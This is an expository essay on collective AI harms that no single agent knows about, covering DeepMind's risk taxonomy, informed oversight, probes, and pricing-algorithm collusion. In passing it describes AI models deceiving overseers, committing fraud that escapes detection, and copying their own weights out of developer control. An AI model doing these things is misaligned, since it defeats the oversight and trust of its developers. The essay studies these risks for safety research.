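# Harmful collective outcomes that no individual AI agent knows about

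## How knowledge separates misalignment from mistakes

Several AI systems acting at the same time can cause a harm that none of them aims at or has any information about. For instance, when competing sellers each let a learning algorithm adjust their prices to earn more profit, the algorithms can end up charging well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate and they exchange no messages. In a flash crash, prices on a financial market fall steeply and largely recover within minutes, and automated trading programs deepen the fall by selling in response to it. Each program manages its own orders, and its instructions need not mention a market crash.

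Results like these are collective outcomes: they come from the combined behaviour of several agents, and no one agent's output would have produced them alone. This makes them awkward to classify as AI harms. An influential scheme that Google DeepMind published in 2025 separates two of its categories by whether the AI system knew about the harm, calling it misalignment if the system knew and a mistake if it did not. But what does it mean for an AI system to know something, and does the question still have an answer when the harm depends on several systems at once?

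An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, without a person approving each step. Its developer is the company or team that builds and trains it, and its user is whoever sets it to work. Many agents learn what to do by reinforcement learning. The developer supplies only a reward, a number that scores results, rather than instructions for particular situations. The agent tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal settings to make actions that earned more reward more likely. An agent can become very good at earning reward without having a description of why its actions earn it. This is partly why it is hard to say what a trained agent knows.

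### The four risk areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the DeepMind scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are mainly concerned with severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but they intend the scheme's four areas to cover harms from AI in general.

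Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, where the system did not know that the outputs would have harmful and unintended consequences. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent running a power grid that does not know a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line, which burns out, and the power fails. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

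The developer does not intend the harm in either misalignment or a mistake, so the distinction depends almost entirely on what the system knew. If the grid agent had known the state of the line and overloaded it anyway, the same outage would count as misalignment.

Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy. A system that knowingly works against its developer is an adversary, and it may behave well in tests because they are tests. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering can largely address them. Developers can test the system, release it in stages, keep it away from situations with extreme stakes, and pass its actions through a "shield" that checks their safety before they take effect. Making the system more capable also helps. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which are much harder for a developer to supply. The paper therefore concentrates on misuse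 and misalignment and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of its scope. A harm assigned to the wrong area may get an unsuitable remedy or no attention from this research programme.

Shah and colleagues also caution that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will mix them. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's control. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they would apply the remedies for both. The caveat addresses the objection that the areas overlap and leave gaps, but it is less help when it is unclear whether a harm meets the knowledge condition.

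DeepMind's researchers have not always defined misalignment in terms of what the AI knows. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the April 2025 announcement of the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) described misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions, with no condition about knowledge. Their example is an agent that, when asked for cinema tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. They also wrote "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes". The paper is the better guide to what the team means, because announcements simplify and because Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend it as the best account of their overall vision.

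### What counts as knowing

In ordinary speech, knowing that an action will do harm means roughly believing it, with good reason, and being able to say so when asked. Shah and colleagues use a much wider notion, and they admit that they chose "knowingly" in their short definition of misalignment for simplicity. Under their precise definition, an AI system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system, its training process, or both. An extrinsic reason lies in the external environment.

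The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody has told the AI system about the funeral. Presumably it would count as misalignment if the user had mentioned the funeral earlier. Similarly, the outage from the overloaded power line doesn't count as misalignment, because the agent didn't know the line's condition.

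Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, counts as misalignment rather than a mistake. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, the user asked a language model (an AI system that produces text) to comment on an argument and said whether they liked or disliked it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80 per cent of the time. There may be two intrinsic reasons for this. The people who rated the model's answers during training may have given better marks to answers that matched their own views. Some part of the model may also infer how the user feels about the argument, and this may influence the evaluation, in which case the model is not really assessing whether the argument is correct.

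A sycophantic model might well justify its verdict by the merits of the argument and leave the user's feelings out altogether. Shah and colleagues would still count those feelings as an intrinsic reason if a probe could find them. A language model computes its output in many steps, and the intermediate numbers are its internal activations. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs and labels each one, here with whether the user likes the argument, then runs the model on them and records the activations. The researcher next trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes

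p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the researcher fits to the labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels well on fresh inputs, the activations carry information about the user's feelings, whatever reasons the model gives in words.

The reasoning is that a system's own account is a poor measure of what drives its behaviour. Shah and colleagues draw a comparison with unconscious bias, which can affect a person's decision even though they are unaware of it and could not describe it. They also give the example of a loan assessment system in which part of the model changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Such a system may be unable to explain itself, but it would be odd to classify its discrimination as a mistake for that reason alone.

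Ordinary probing is purely correlational, as Shah and colleagues point out. It can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. This matters for the definition because a reason has to make a difference to the output. A successful probe therefore does not prove that there is an intrinsic reason, and a failed probe does not rule one out, because researchers can probe only for factors they thought to label. Probes can still be useful in practice. Shah and Farquhar report that their team's interpretability researchers worked on probes and helped to implement the misuse safeguards that Google runs in production.

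Shah and colleagues have a further reason for counting the training process as part of what an AI system "knows". Suppose a developer trains a system to trade on the stock market, rewarding it for making money and penalising it whenever someone catches it at insider trading. Training then favours fraud that escapes notice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it might even favour a system that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. Someone who examined only that system's beliefs would find no knowledge of wrongdoing and would have to call the fraud a mistake. But the rewards clearly led to the fraud, and including the training process lets Shah and colleagues classify it as misalignment.

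This is far from the ordinary meaning of "know". Under the short definition, the system knows about a harm, but under the precise one it "knows" about a reason for its output, which need not include any information about harm. A sycophantic model can represent the user's feelings in its activations without representing anything about the bad decision the user goes on to make. Whether a system counts as knowing may therefore depend on whether one looks for the harm or the reason.

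The phrase "in principle" also needs care, because an AI system could in principle predict many things that it never works out, and Shah and colleagues set no limit on the effort. The difficulty shows in their present-day example of a mistake, where an AI system fails to recognise sarcasm and passes on, as serious advice, the suggestion to put glue on a pizza so that the cheese sticks. No obvious information was missing, since the system had the text, but it lacked the ability to read it correctly. Shah and colleagues do say that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, but the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons fits missing information much better than missing ability.

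### Two definitions of structural risk

A long series of harmless-looking outputs can also cause harm that nobody knew about, so mistakes must be distinguished from this kind of harm too. Shah and colleagues count a sequence of outputs as a mistake only if it is short enough that the social and technical surroundings stay roughly constant throughout. Harms from longer sequences fall under structural risks, which the paper defines in two ways that do not quite match.

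The summary at the front defines a structural risk as a harm that arises from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have averted just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have happened if any one of those things had been different, and it applies however quickly the harm develops. The later chapter on risk areas has no condition about single changes. There, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause extends over so long a period that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract it.

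A harm can pass one test without passing the other. One that needed many parties but was over before anyone could step in would pass only the first. Conversely, Shah and colleagues count as a structural risk the possibility that everyone comes to rely on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, making present values permanent. That could happen slowly and without anyone intending it, yet changing the one assistant might well be enough to prevent it. Most of their other examples are also slow social changes, such as AI companions drawing people away from human relationships, or humans gradually losing control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, which is probably why the definition includes slowness.

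Neither version depends on what anyone knew. The second depends on intention, which differs from knowledge because an agent can foresee a result without aiming at it. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues add that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people, would be primarily structural risks. They therefore expected harms from interactions among AI systems to fall mainly in this area, the one for which the paper offers no method. DeepMind has since begun to fund work on it. Heaven reports in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start* that the company and several other organisations have announced $10 million for research on the dangers of AI agents interacting online.

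### Informed oversight and its limit

Shah and colleagues define "know" this broadly because the defence against misalignment they want to build, informed oversight, depends on it. By definition, a misaligned output has intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. Suppose that an overseer knows everything the system "knew" when it produced the output, and always decides correctly whether to endorse an output. The overseer then sees all the intrinsic reasons and rejects any output that rests on a bad one, so no misaligned output gets through. If "everything the system knows" covered only what the system can put into words, an overseer could learn all of it and still miss a hidden bias.

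The overseer might ask a system that has proposed a plan to describe the plan's main side effects. If the system answers honestly, the overseer learns about them. To answer dishonestly, the system must decide to hide them, and that decision would appear somewhere in its internal processing. Shah and colleagues regard this approach as tractable in principle because misalignment is a property of the model. For a given input, one can assess it by examining the model alone, whereas assessing mistakes and structural risks requires examining the setting in which the model operates. The researchers leave open whether the approach will work in practice, especially for systems more capable than their overseers.

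An older form of the idea appears in the LessWrong entry *informed oversight*, which concerns an agent B that has to evaluate the action of another agent, A. One proposal there is to let B see A's thought processes along with the action, so that B can use all the information A has. This requires B to understand something about how A's mind works. If it succeeds, B's evaluation is good from A's perspective, but B learns nothing about the rest of the world that A doesn't already know.

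Shah and colleagues concede that the reason for a harm is sometimes in the environment, so the overseer has nothing to find in the AI system. Suppose someone asks a system to design a new chemical compound, and the compound turns out to be unexpectedly destructive, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Shah and colleagues would generally class such a case as a mistake, which needs other methods.

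Earlier, johnswentworth (2022) made a much stronger version of the same argument in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, claiming that an AI could cause even a catastrophe as a side effect it never considers, and that asking the AI about its plans would not help much because the overseers do not know which questions matter. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, was sceptical in the comments. He argued that as long as people oversee a misaligned AI and can turn it off, it has to discard the easy plans that would give it away, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some process that tracks what people will notice. This is a fair reply about an AI that seizes power, but it is much less convincing for the destructive compound, where the AI has nothing to conceal.

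Another commenter on johnswentworth's post, leogao, placed unrecognised side effects on a spectrum. At one end, the AI could have worked out its impact and was negligent; at the other, the harm happens even though the AI tried its hardest to prevent it. The negligent cases are hard to classify under the DeepMind definitions. They seem to count as misalignment because the system could in principle have predicted the consequence, which sounds like an intrinsic reason, but they also resemble mistakes because it did not know of the consequence in any ordinary sense.

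## What it means for no agent to know an outcome

An AI system that could have worked out a harm, but never did, is somewhere between knowing and not knowing about it. For collective outcomes, it therefore helps to distinguish four grades of knowledge rather than a plain yes or no.

Suppose a haulage company's AI agent books lorries into a warehouse yard, and at nine o'clock the yard jams. The jam was *reportable* if the agent would have predicted it when asked. It was *represented* if the agent would not have mentioned it, but either a researcher could have read the coming jam from the agent's internal activations or the information was already affecting its bookings. It was *derivable* if the agent had the full list of bookings and the size of the yard but never compared them. It was *absent* if the agent had only its own company's bookings, which were equally consistent with a jammed yard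 and a half-empty one, depending on what other companies had booked.

Halpern and Moses (1990) argue in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that there is no single correct answer to what it means for a processor to know a fact. For some purposes it knows only what appears explicitly in its database, and for others it knows whatever it could deduce from the information it has. They mainly use a definition of the second, broader kind, in which agent i knows p, written K_i p, if p holds in every possible situation that agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one.

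Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, however much work it would take to derive. K_i p is therefore true for derivable outcomes as well as represented and reportable ones, and false only when the outcome is absent. Knowledge is also all or nothing, so an agent whose information makes a jam 90 per cent likely does not know that there will be one. The "intrinsic reasons" in DeepMind's definition of misalignment are about as broad, since they include anything the system could in principle predict.

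Researchers have measured the gap between what a model represents and what it can report. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three small language models, such as who wrote a certain book or who is married to whom. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. A model's knowledge of the answer is then

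K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The value depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which the researchers trained on separate questions so that it could not memorise the answers. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score in all three models, by 40 per cent on average, with gaps from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so anyone who only asked the model would have concluded that it didn't know.

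An answer can also stay derivable but unknown when a model holds two facts and fails to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models answered two simple questions correctly but failed a question that joined them. Often the model had retrieved the linking fact early in its computation but did not use it later. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a text in which finding a person's birth year required following a link first. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over other models disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of background text. These results show that a model can have everything it needs for a conclusion and not reach it. They are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, though, because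 these are small research models and a system that writes out its reasoning has more chances to combine facts.

### Pooling what several agents know

Halpern and Moses say that a group G has distributed knowledge of p, written D_G p, if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know p. For example, G has distributed knowledge of p if one member knows q and another knows that q implies p. More generally, D_G p is true if p holds in every situation that no member can rule out.

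Their example is deadlock in a computer network. Program A may be waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. Each program knows which one it is waiting for, but none knows that the wait will never end, even though their three records together imply it. A detection algorithm that collects the records turns this distributed knowledge into knowledge that at least one member has.

If K_i p is false for every agent i, D_G p may still be true, meaning that no agent knows the outcome but it can be derived from their combined information. A better exchange of information could then give warning of the harm. If D_G p is also false, the outcome depends on something that none of the agents knows. Exchanging information would then not be enough, and somebody would have to find out a new fact.

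Distributed knowledge (D_G) describes the situation before anyone communicates, so it is closer to what an outsider with access to everyone's information would know than to what the members would learn in a meeting. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) points out that it is not quite what the members could find out by talking to each other, although people often explain it that way. For example, two agents can have distributed knowledge that "p is true and agent 1 does not know it", but agent 1 can never come to know this, however long they talk, because learning p makes the second half false.

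Ågotnes and Wáng therefore add a separate operator, R_G, for what is true after the members have shared everything. It follows from their rules that for a plain fact p, one that does not mention anybody's knowledge,

R_G K_i p is true exactly when D_G p is true

for each member i. The popular explanation is thus correct for plain facts. In the same logic, as *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) notes, any formula about what holds after sharing is equivalent to one without the new operator, so sharing brings out only what the group already had. Forecasts of the agents' own behaviour need more care, because agents that learn where their actions are leading may act differently, and then the forecast fails.

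Members of real groups also share much less than they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks in which language-model agents must choose between several options. Each agent gets only some of the facts, so none can identify the right option alone, though a single agent with all the facts can. Psychologists have long given human groups similar tasks, and found that people tend to discuss what everyone already knows much more than what only one of them knows. These groups find the right option less often than groups whose members all start with the full information. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models reproduce many of these failures on HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Letting agents talk to each other therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them will learn what they jointly know.

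### Two booksellers and a runaway price

A small, well-documented case occurred on Amazon in the spring of 2011. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a member of his biology laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page for the next week and worked out what was happening. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

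0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and ten rounds multiplied them by nearly eleven. The recorded prices fit this closely. Starting from the first price that Eisen saw, the two rules put bordeebook at $3,536,674 two rounds later, and the listing read $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds come within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April.

The next day profnath's price was down to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. At one round a day, climbing from there to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, so presumably nobody had checked the prices for a long time. After the correction the price rose again, and Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April.

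Each rule is harmless alone. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered from it, keeping the difference in price. Bordeebook had much more positive feedback than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra for its reliability. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's rule stops just below that price and bordeebook's stops about 27 per cent above it. The prices keep rising only because the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If bordeebook had multiplied profnath's price by less than about 1.0017, both prices would have fallen.

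Let p be the fact that each round raises both prices. Profnath's program contained the factor 0.9983, which is compatible with rising or falling prices, depending on the other seller. Bordeebook's program contained the factor 1.270589, which is also compatible with both, because prices would have fallen if its rival had undercut it by 25 per cent. So K_1 p and K_2 p are both false. But D_G p is true for the two programs together, because their rules combined give both factors, and the product of the factors is greater than 1.

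This assumes that the programs kept no record of earlier prices. Eisen had access to neither program and still recovered both factors from the public listings. If one program had stored a week of listings, the runaway would have been derivable from its records alone. For Halpern and Moses, an agent's knowledge depends on what it has observed so far and how much of this it retains, so an outcome can be absent from that knowledge when it begins and become derivable as it unfolds. The programs also had each day's price but, as Eisen remarks, no check on whether it was sane.

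The height of the peak, however, depended on the day somebody noticed, and neither program had any information about that. Pooling their data would have revealed that the price was climbing but not that it would stop at $23,698,655.93. Whether an outcome counts as distributed knowledge may therefore depend on how precisely one describes it.

### Schelling's line of neighbours

The booksellers' programs were so simple that it is no surprise they did not know the outcome. People who can see and care about their surroundings may be equally unaware of what they are producing together. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Schelling asked how far neighbourhoods might separate by colour through individual choices alone, leaving aside organised discrimination and income differences. He ran the experiments by hand.

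In one of them, 70 people live along a line, 35 of them stars (shown as +) and 35 zeros, in random order. Everyone counts the four nearest people on each side as neighbours and wants at least half of them to be of their own kind. (The rule is adapted slightly for those near the ends.) At first 26 people are discontented. They take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest place that meets the demand, and nobody tries to anticipate what the others will do. Some who were content become discontented as their neighbours change, and eight people need to move in a second round. After that everyone is content. The line began as 39 short runs of like people, the longest with only five. Here are the first few people at the start, and below them the whole line at the end:

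```
0+000++0+00...
00000000+++++++++++++++0000000000+++++++++++++++0000000000000000++++++
```

The line has 540 neighbour relations, counting each person's neighbours separately. Only people near one of the five boundaries have neighbours of the other kind, and each boundary accounts for 20 relations between unlike people. That leaves 440 of the 540, or 81.5 per cent, between people of the same kind, though nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty people have no neighbour of the other kind. Schelling's printed result has one star too many, but this does not affect the counts. Strict alternation of stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

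Nobody in the model aims at six large clusters or can foresee them from a view of eight neighbours. Schelling compares this to how people's saving decisions can cause a depression that no saver intends or needs to be aware of. The final line follows from the starting positions, the preferences and the rules of movement, including the order of turns, so a group whose members had all this between them would have distributed knowledge of it. But that knowledge would only be derivable, and someone would still have to work through the moves. Schelling knew all the rules in advance and still found the result more striking than he could easily have guessed.

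If the pooled information leaves out the order of turns, it no longer determines the exact final arrangement. Schelling also played the game on a board of 208 squares with 138 pieces, divided into zeros and stars. At the start, on average 53 per cent of a zero's neighbours and 46 per cent of a star's were of its own kind. In one final arrangement, the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths. He found that the order of moves greatly affected the particular pattern but had little effect on its general character. A group might therefore be able to deduce that it is heading for segregation, but not who will end up next to whom.

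### Cases that look similar

Some harms resemble these but are not collective outcomes that no agent knows about. For example, one agent may lack a private fact. Shah and colleagues mention that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. Pooling would help here too, because a doctor or nurse has the missing fact. But this harm comes from a single system's decision, whereas the price of the fly book could not have kept rising without both sellers. Other cases fall in between. Shah and colleagues describe AI systems that divide a task into nested subtasks, so that whatever handles a subtask may not know the goals and constraints set at the top. This could count as one agent with a gap in its information or as several agents failing to pool theirs, depending on where one draws the boundary of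 an agent.

Secret collusion can look even more like collective ignorance. If sellers agree through hidden messages to keep prices high, their prices may look no different from those set by independent programs. But in this case every seller knows the outcome, so K_i p is true of each of them. If they agreed openly among themselves, the agreement is also what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Only the customers and the regulator are ignorant. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that no agent knew just because none will admit it, particularly as some models represent facts that they never put into words.

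Overuse of a shared resource can be a collective harm that every agent knows about. Suppose the crews of several fishing boats can all see that the stock is collapsing. Each crew keeps fishing, because if it stopped it would lose its income and leave the fish to the others. No single crew could prevent the collapse. As Schelling observes, people acting individually can often change only their own position within a result and not the result itself. More information would not help these crews, who need a catch limit that binds everyone.

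### Knowing and intending

The fishing crews know that the stock will collapse, but they do not intend it. An agent intends an outcome if it chooses its actions in order to bring that outcome about. One way to test this is to ask what the agent would do if those actions stopped working. If the fish stayed plentiful, the crews would be glad and would not look for another way to wipe them out. By contrast, the members of a price cartel would take further steps to raise prices if prices fell despite their agreement.

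Agents can also intend a collective outcome without knowing that it will happen. Halpern and Moses discuss a well-known puzzle in which two generals on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but either would lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If the first general proposes an attack at dawn, he can't be sure that the message arrived, so the second sends back an acknowledgement. But the second can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and without it the first won't attack. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, so neither general can be certain that the other will join the attack they both want.

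An outcome alone does not show whether the agents knew about it or intended it. Schelling warns that one usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern, since a sharply divided town may consist of people who would have been happy with an even mixture. DeepMind's scheme needs the concepts of both knowledge and intention. If AI agents ran the fishing boats, saw the collapse coming and kept fishing against their developers' wishes, they would be causing harm knowingly but not intentionally. This would seem to meet the short definition of misalignment and, if the decline were slow enough, the definition of structural risks as slow harms that nobody intends.

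## Learning algorithms that settle on high prices

The two booksellers' programs followed rules that somebody had written. When a pricing program learns its own rule, even its developer may not know what the rule is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Although the algorithms could not communicate, their prices almost always settled above the competitive level. Other researchers have since reproduced the high prices, but they disagree about why neither algorithm undercuts the other, and so about what each has learned.

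### A market with two sellers

In each round of the simulation, both sellers set a price at the same moment. A unit costs each of them c = 1 to supply, and seller i sells

q_i = e^((a − p_i)/μ) / (e^((a − p_1)/μ) + e^((a − p_2)/μ) + 1)

units. Here a = 2 is the quality of the products, μ = 0.25 measures how different they seem to buyers, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying neither. The seller's profit is (p_i − c) × q_i.

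The competitive price in this market is about 1.473. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price, so it is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximizes the two sellers' joint profit. At the competitive price, each exponential is e^2.108, or 8.23, so each seller sells 8.23/17.46 = 0.471 units and earns a profit of 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. At the monopoly price, the same calculation gives each seller a profit of about 0.338.

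A collusion index shows where an observed price lies between these two:

index = (price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Pairs of algorithms typically reach an index of about 0.668, or a price of 1.473 + 0.668 × 0.452 = 1.775. The last column below shows what buyers gain from the market, using the standard formula for this kind of demand, which is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the equation for q_i.

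| | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.473 | 0.2230 | 0.715 |
| Index of 0.668 | 1.775 | 0.3220 | 0.445 |
| Monopoly | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.327 |

At a price of 1.775, buyers lose 0.27 per round compared with competition, while the sellers together gain only 0.20. This price is two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it brings the sellers 86 per cent of the possible extra profit, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. The difference matters when comparing studies, because some measure price and others measure profit.

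At a price of 1.775, each seller also has a short-term incentive to undercut the other. If one cut its price to 1.62 and the other stayed at 1.775, the first seller's profit for that round would rise from 0.322 to 0.353, and the second's would fall to 0.237. Human sellers sometimes keep their prices high because they expect a rival to retaliate against a cut. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no agreement and don't communicate.

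### How Q-learning chooses a price

The algorithms use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97. The only history it uses is the pair of prices charged in the previous round, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each state s and price a, it stores Q(s, a), its estimate of all the profit that will follow if it charges a in state s. The agent is thus a table with 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 entries.

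After each round, the algorithm changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × the highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, so each new estimate is 85 per cent old value and 15 per cent new evidence. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, profit in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as profit now. A steady profit of 0.322 per round is therefore worth 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44.

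Suppose that both sellers have been charging 1.775 and that one tries 1.62, a price to which its table gives a value of 6.40. It earns 0.353, more than usual. But the rival tends to cut its own price after such a move, so the best entry for the next state is only 5.90. The update gives

0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 5.90) = 6.33

and the estimate goes down although the round itself was profitable. (The profit is from the demand formula; the table values are invented.) The algorithm has taken account of the rival's reaction without predicting it or even registering it as a reaction.

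An algorithm that always chose the price with the highest entry would never learn about the other prices. Q-learning therefore explores by sometimes picking a price at random. Calvano and colleagues set the probability of a random pick in round t to e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004. Every price is random at the start, about 67 per cent are after 100,000 rounds, and just under 2 per cent are after a million. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and ended a session once both algorithms' preferred prices had stayed the same in every state for 100,000 rounds.

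### What the table holds and lacks

After training, the agent consists entirely of these 3,375 numbers, one value for each price in each state. Nothing in the table marks 1.473 as the competitive price. That figure comes from researchers who know the costs and the demand formula. As Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Q-learning does not even distinguish higher prices from lower ones. It treats the 15 prices as labels with no order.

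The table also has no entry for the 0.27 that buyers lose. It has no model of what the rival earns, what it is trying to do, or what it will charge next. The rival's last price is half of each row's label, and its habits affect the entries only through the agent's resulting profits. Unlike a seller run by a language model, a Q-learning agent cannot give a reason for its price.

During training, each agent receives more information than it keeps. In every round it observes both prices and its own profit. An economist with a full log of these observations from both sellers could work out the competitive price and see that the actual price was higher. But the algorithm keeps no log, because it discards each observation after using it to adjust one entry.

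### The case for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, count high prices as collusion only if they are sustained by a reward-punishment scheme, in which each seller keeps its price up because it would lose by cutting it. Sellers that charge high prices because they fail to notice a chance to earn more are not colluding in this sense.

To find out which they had, they let a pair settle and then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price. From 1.78, for example, it dropped about 13 per cent to 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the first cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the algorithm's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

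After a small forced price cut, both algorithms cut their prices further in the next round before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that the further cut makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if the pair were just a stable system returning to rest. They also tested algorithms under conditions where punishment could not work. Some had no memory, so they could not respond to a price cut, and others gave so little weight to future profit that punishment would not deter them. The extra profit nearly disappeared in both cases. With a discount factor of δ = 0.35, it fell from more than 80 per cent of the possible gain to 16 per cent, and the coarse set of prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points.

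*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) gives some support from a simpler market, where researchers can read the learned strategies. It reports that Q-learning algorithms there also learned to punish price cuts, and that the most successful followed a rule known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma: keep doing what worked and change after a bad result.

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction to classify collusion as genuine or spurious. It is genuine if the algorithms refrain from cutting prices because retaliation would make a cut unprofitable, and spurious if they have failed to learn that a cut would be profitable. The paper traces some spurious cases to the way algorithms explore. In a market where both sellers offered the same product at a cost of 1 and buyers would pay up to 2, algorithms with no memory that explored at random settled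 at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When the algorithms instead began with inflated estimates for every price and tried each until its estimate came down, they settled on much higher prices. Algorithms with no memory cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, so those high prices had to result from a failure to learn.

If the original experiment is correctly classified as genuine collusion, each agent has a rule that helps to sustain the high price. The agent would still have no information about buyers' losses, but the low values its table gives to undercutting would in effect record that undercutting does not pay against this rival, and that information would guide its behaviour.

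### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then stopped all learning and exploration before testing them. The pairs reached an average index of 0.668. When the researchers forced one algorithm in each pair to cut its price, they got the same result as Calvano and colleagues. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.775 to about the competitive level, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices.

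They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which benefits the rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival again cut its price, to about 1.51, and the pair again returned to its usual prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already reported this pattern in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, along with cases in which algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those too. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, but Calvano and colleagues replied that some textbook punishment strategies also respond to any departure from the usual price, including increases. They still found it puzzling that trial and error would produce such a strategy.

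Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also made a more damaging finding about the return to high prices. Once two agents stop learning and exploring, each pair of prices fully determines the next. With only 225 states, prices must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. The researchers followed all 225 starting points and found that, for 914 of the pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same pattern. In these cases prices would return to the old level after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that the agents are enforcing anything. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same feature in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign of robust cooperation.

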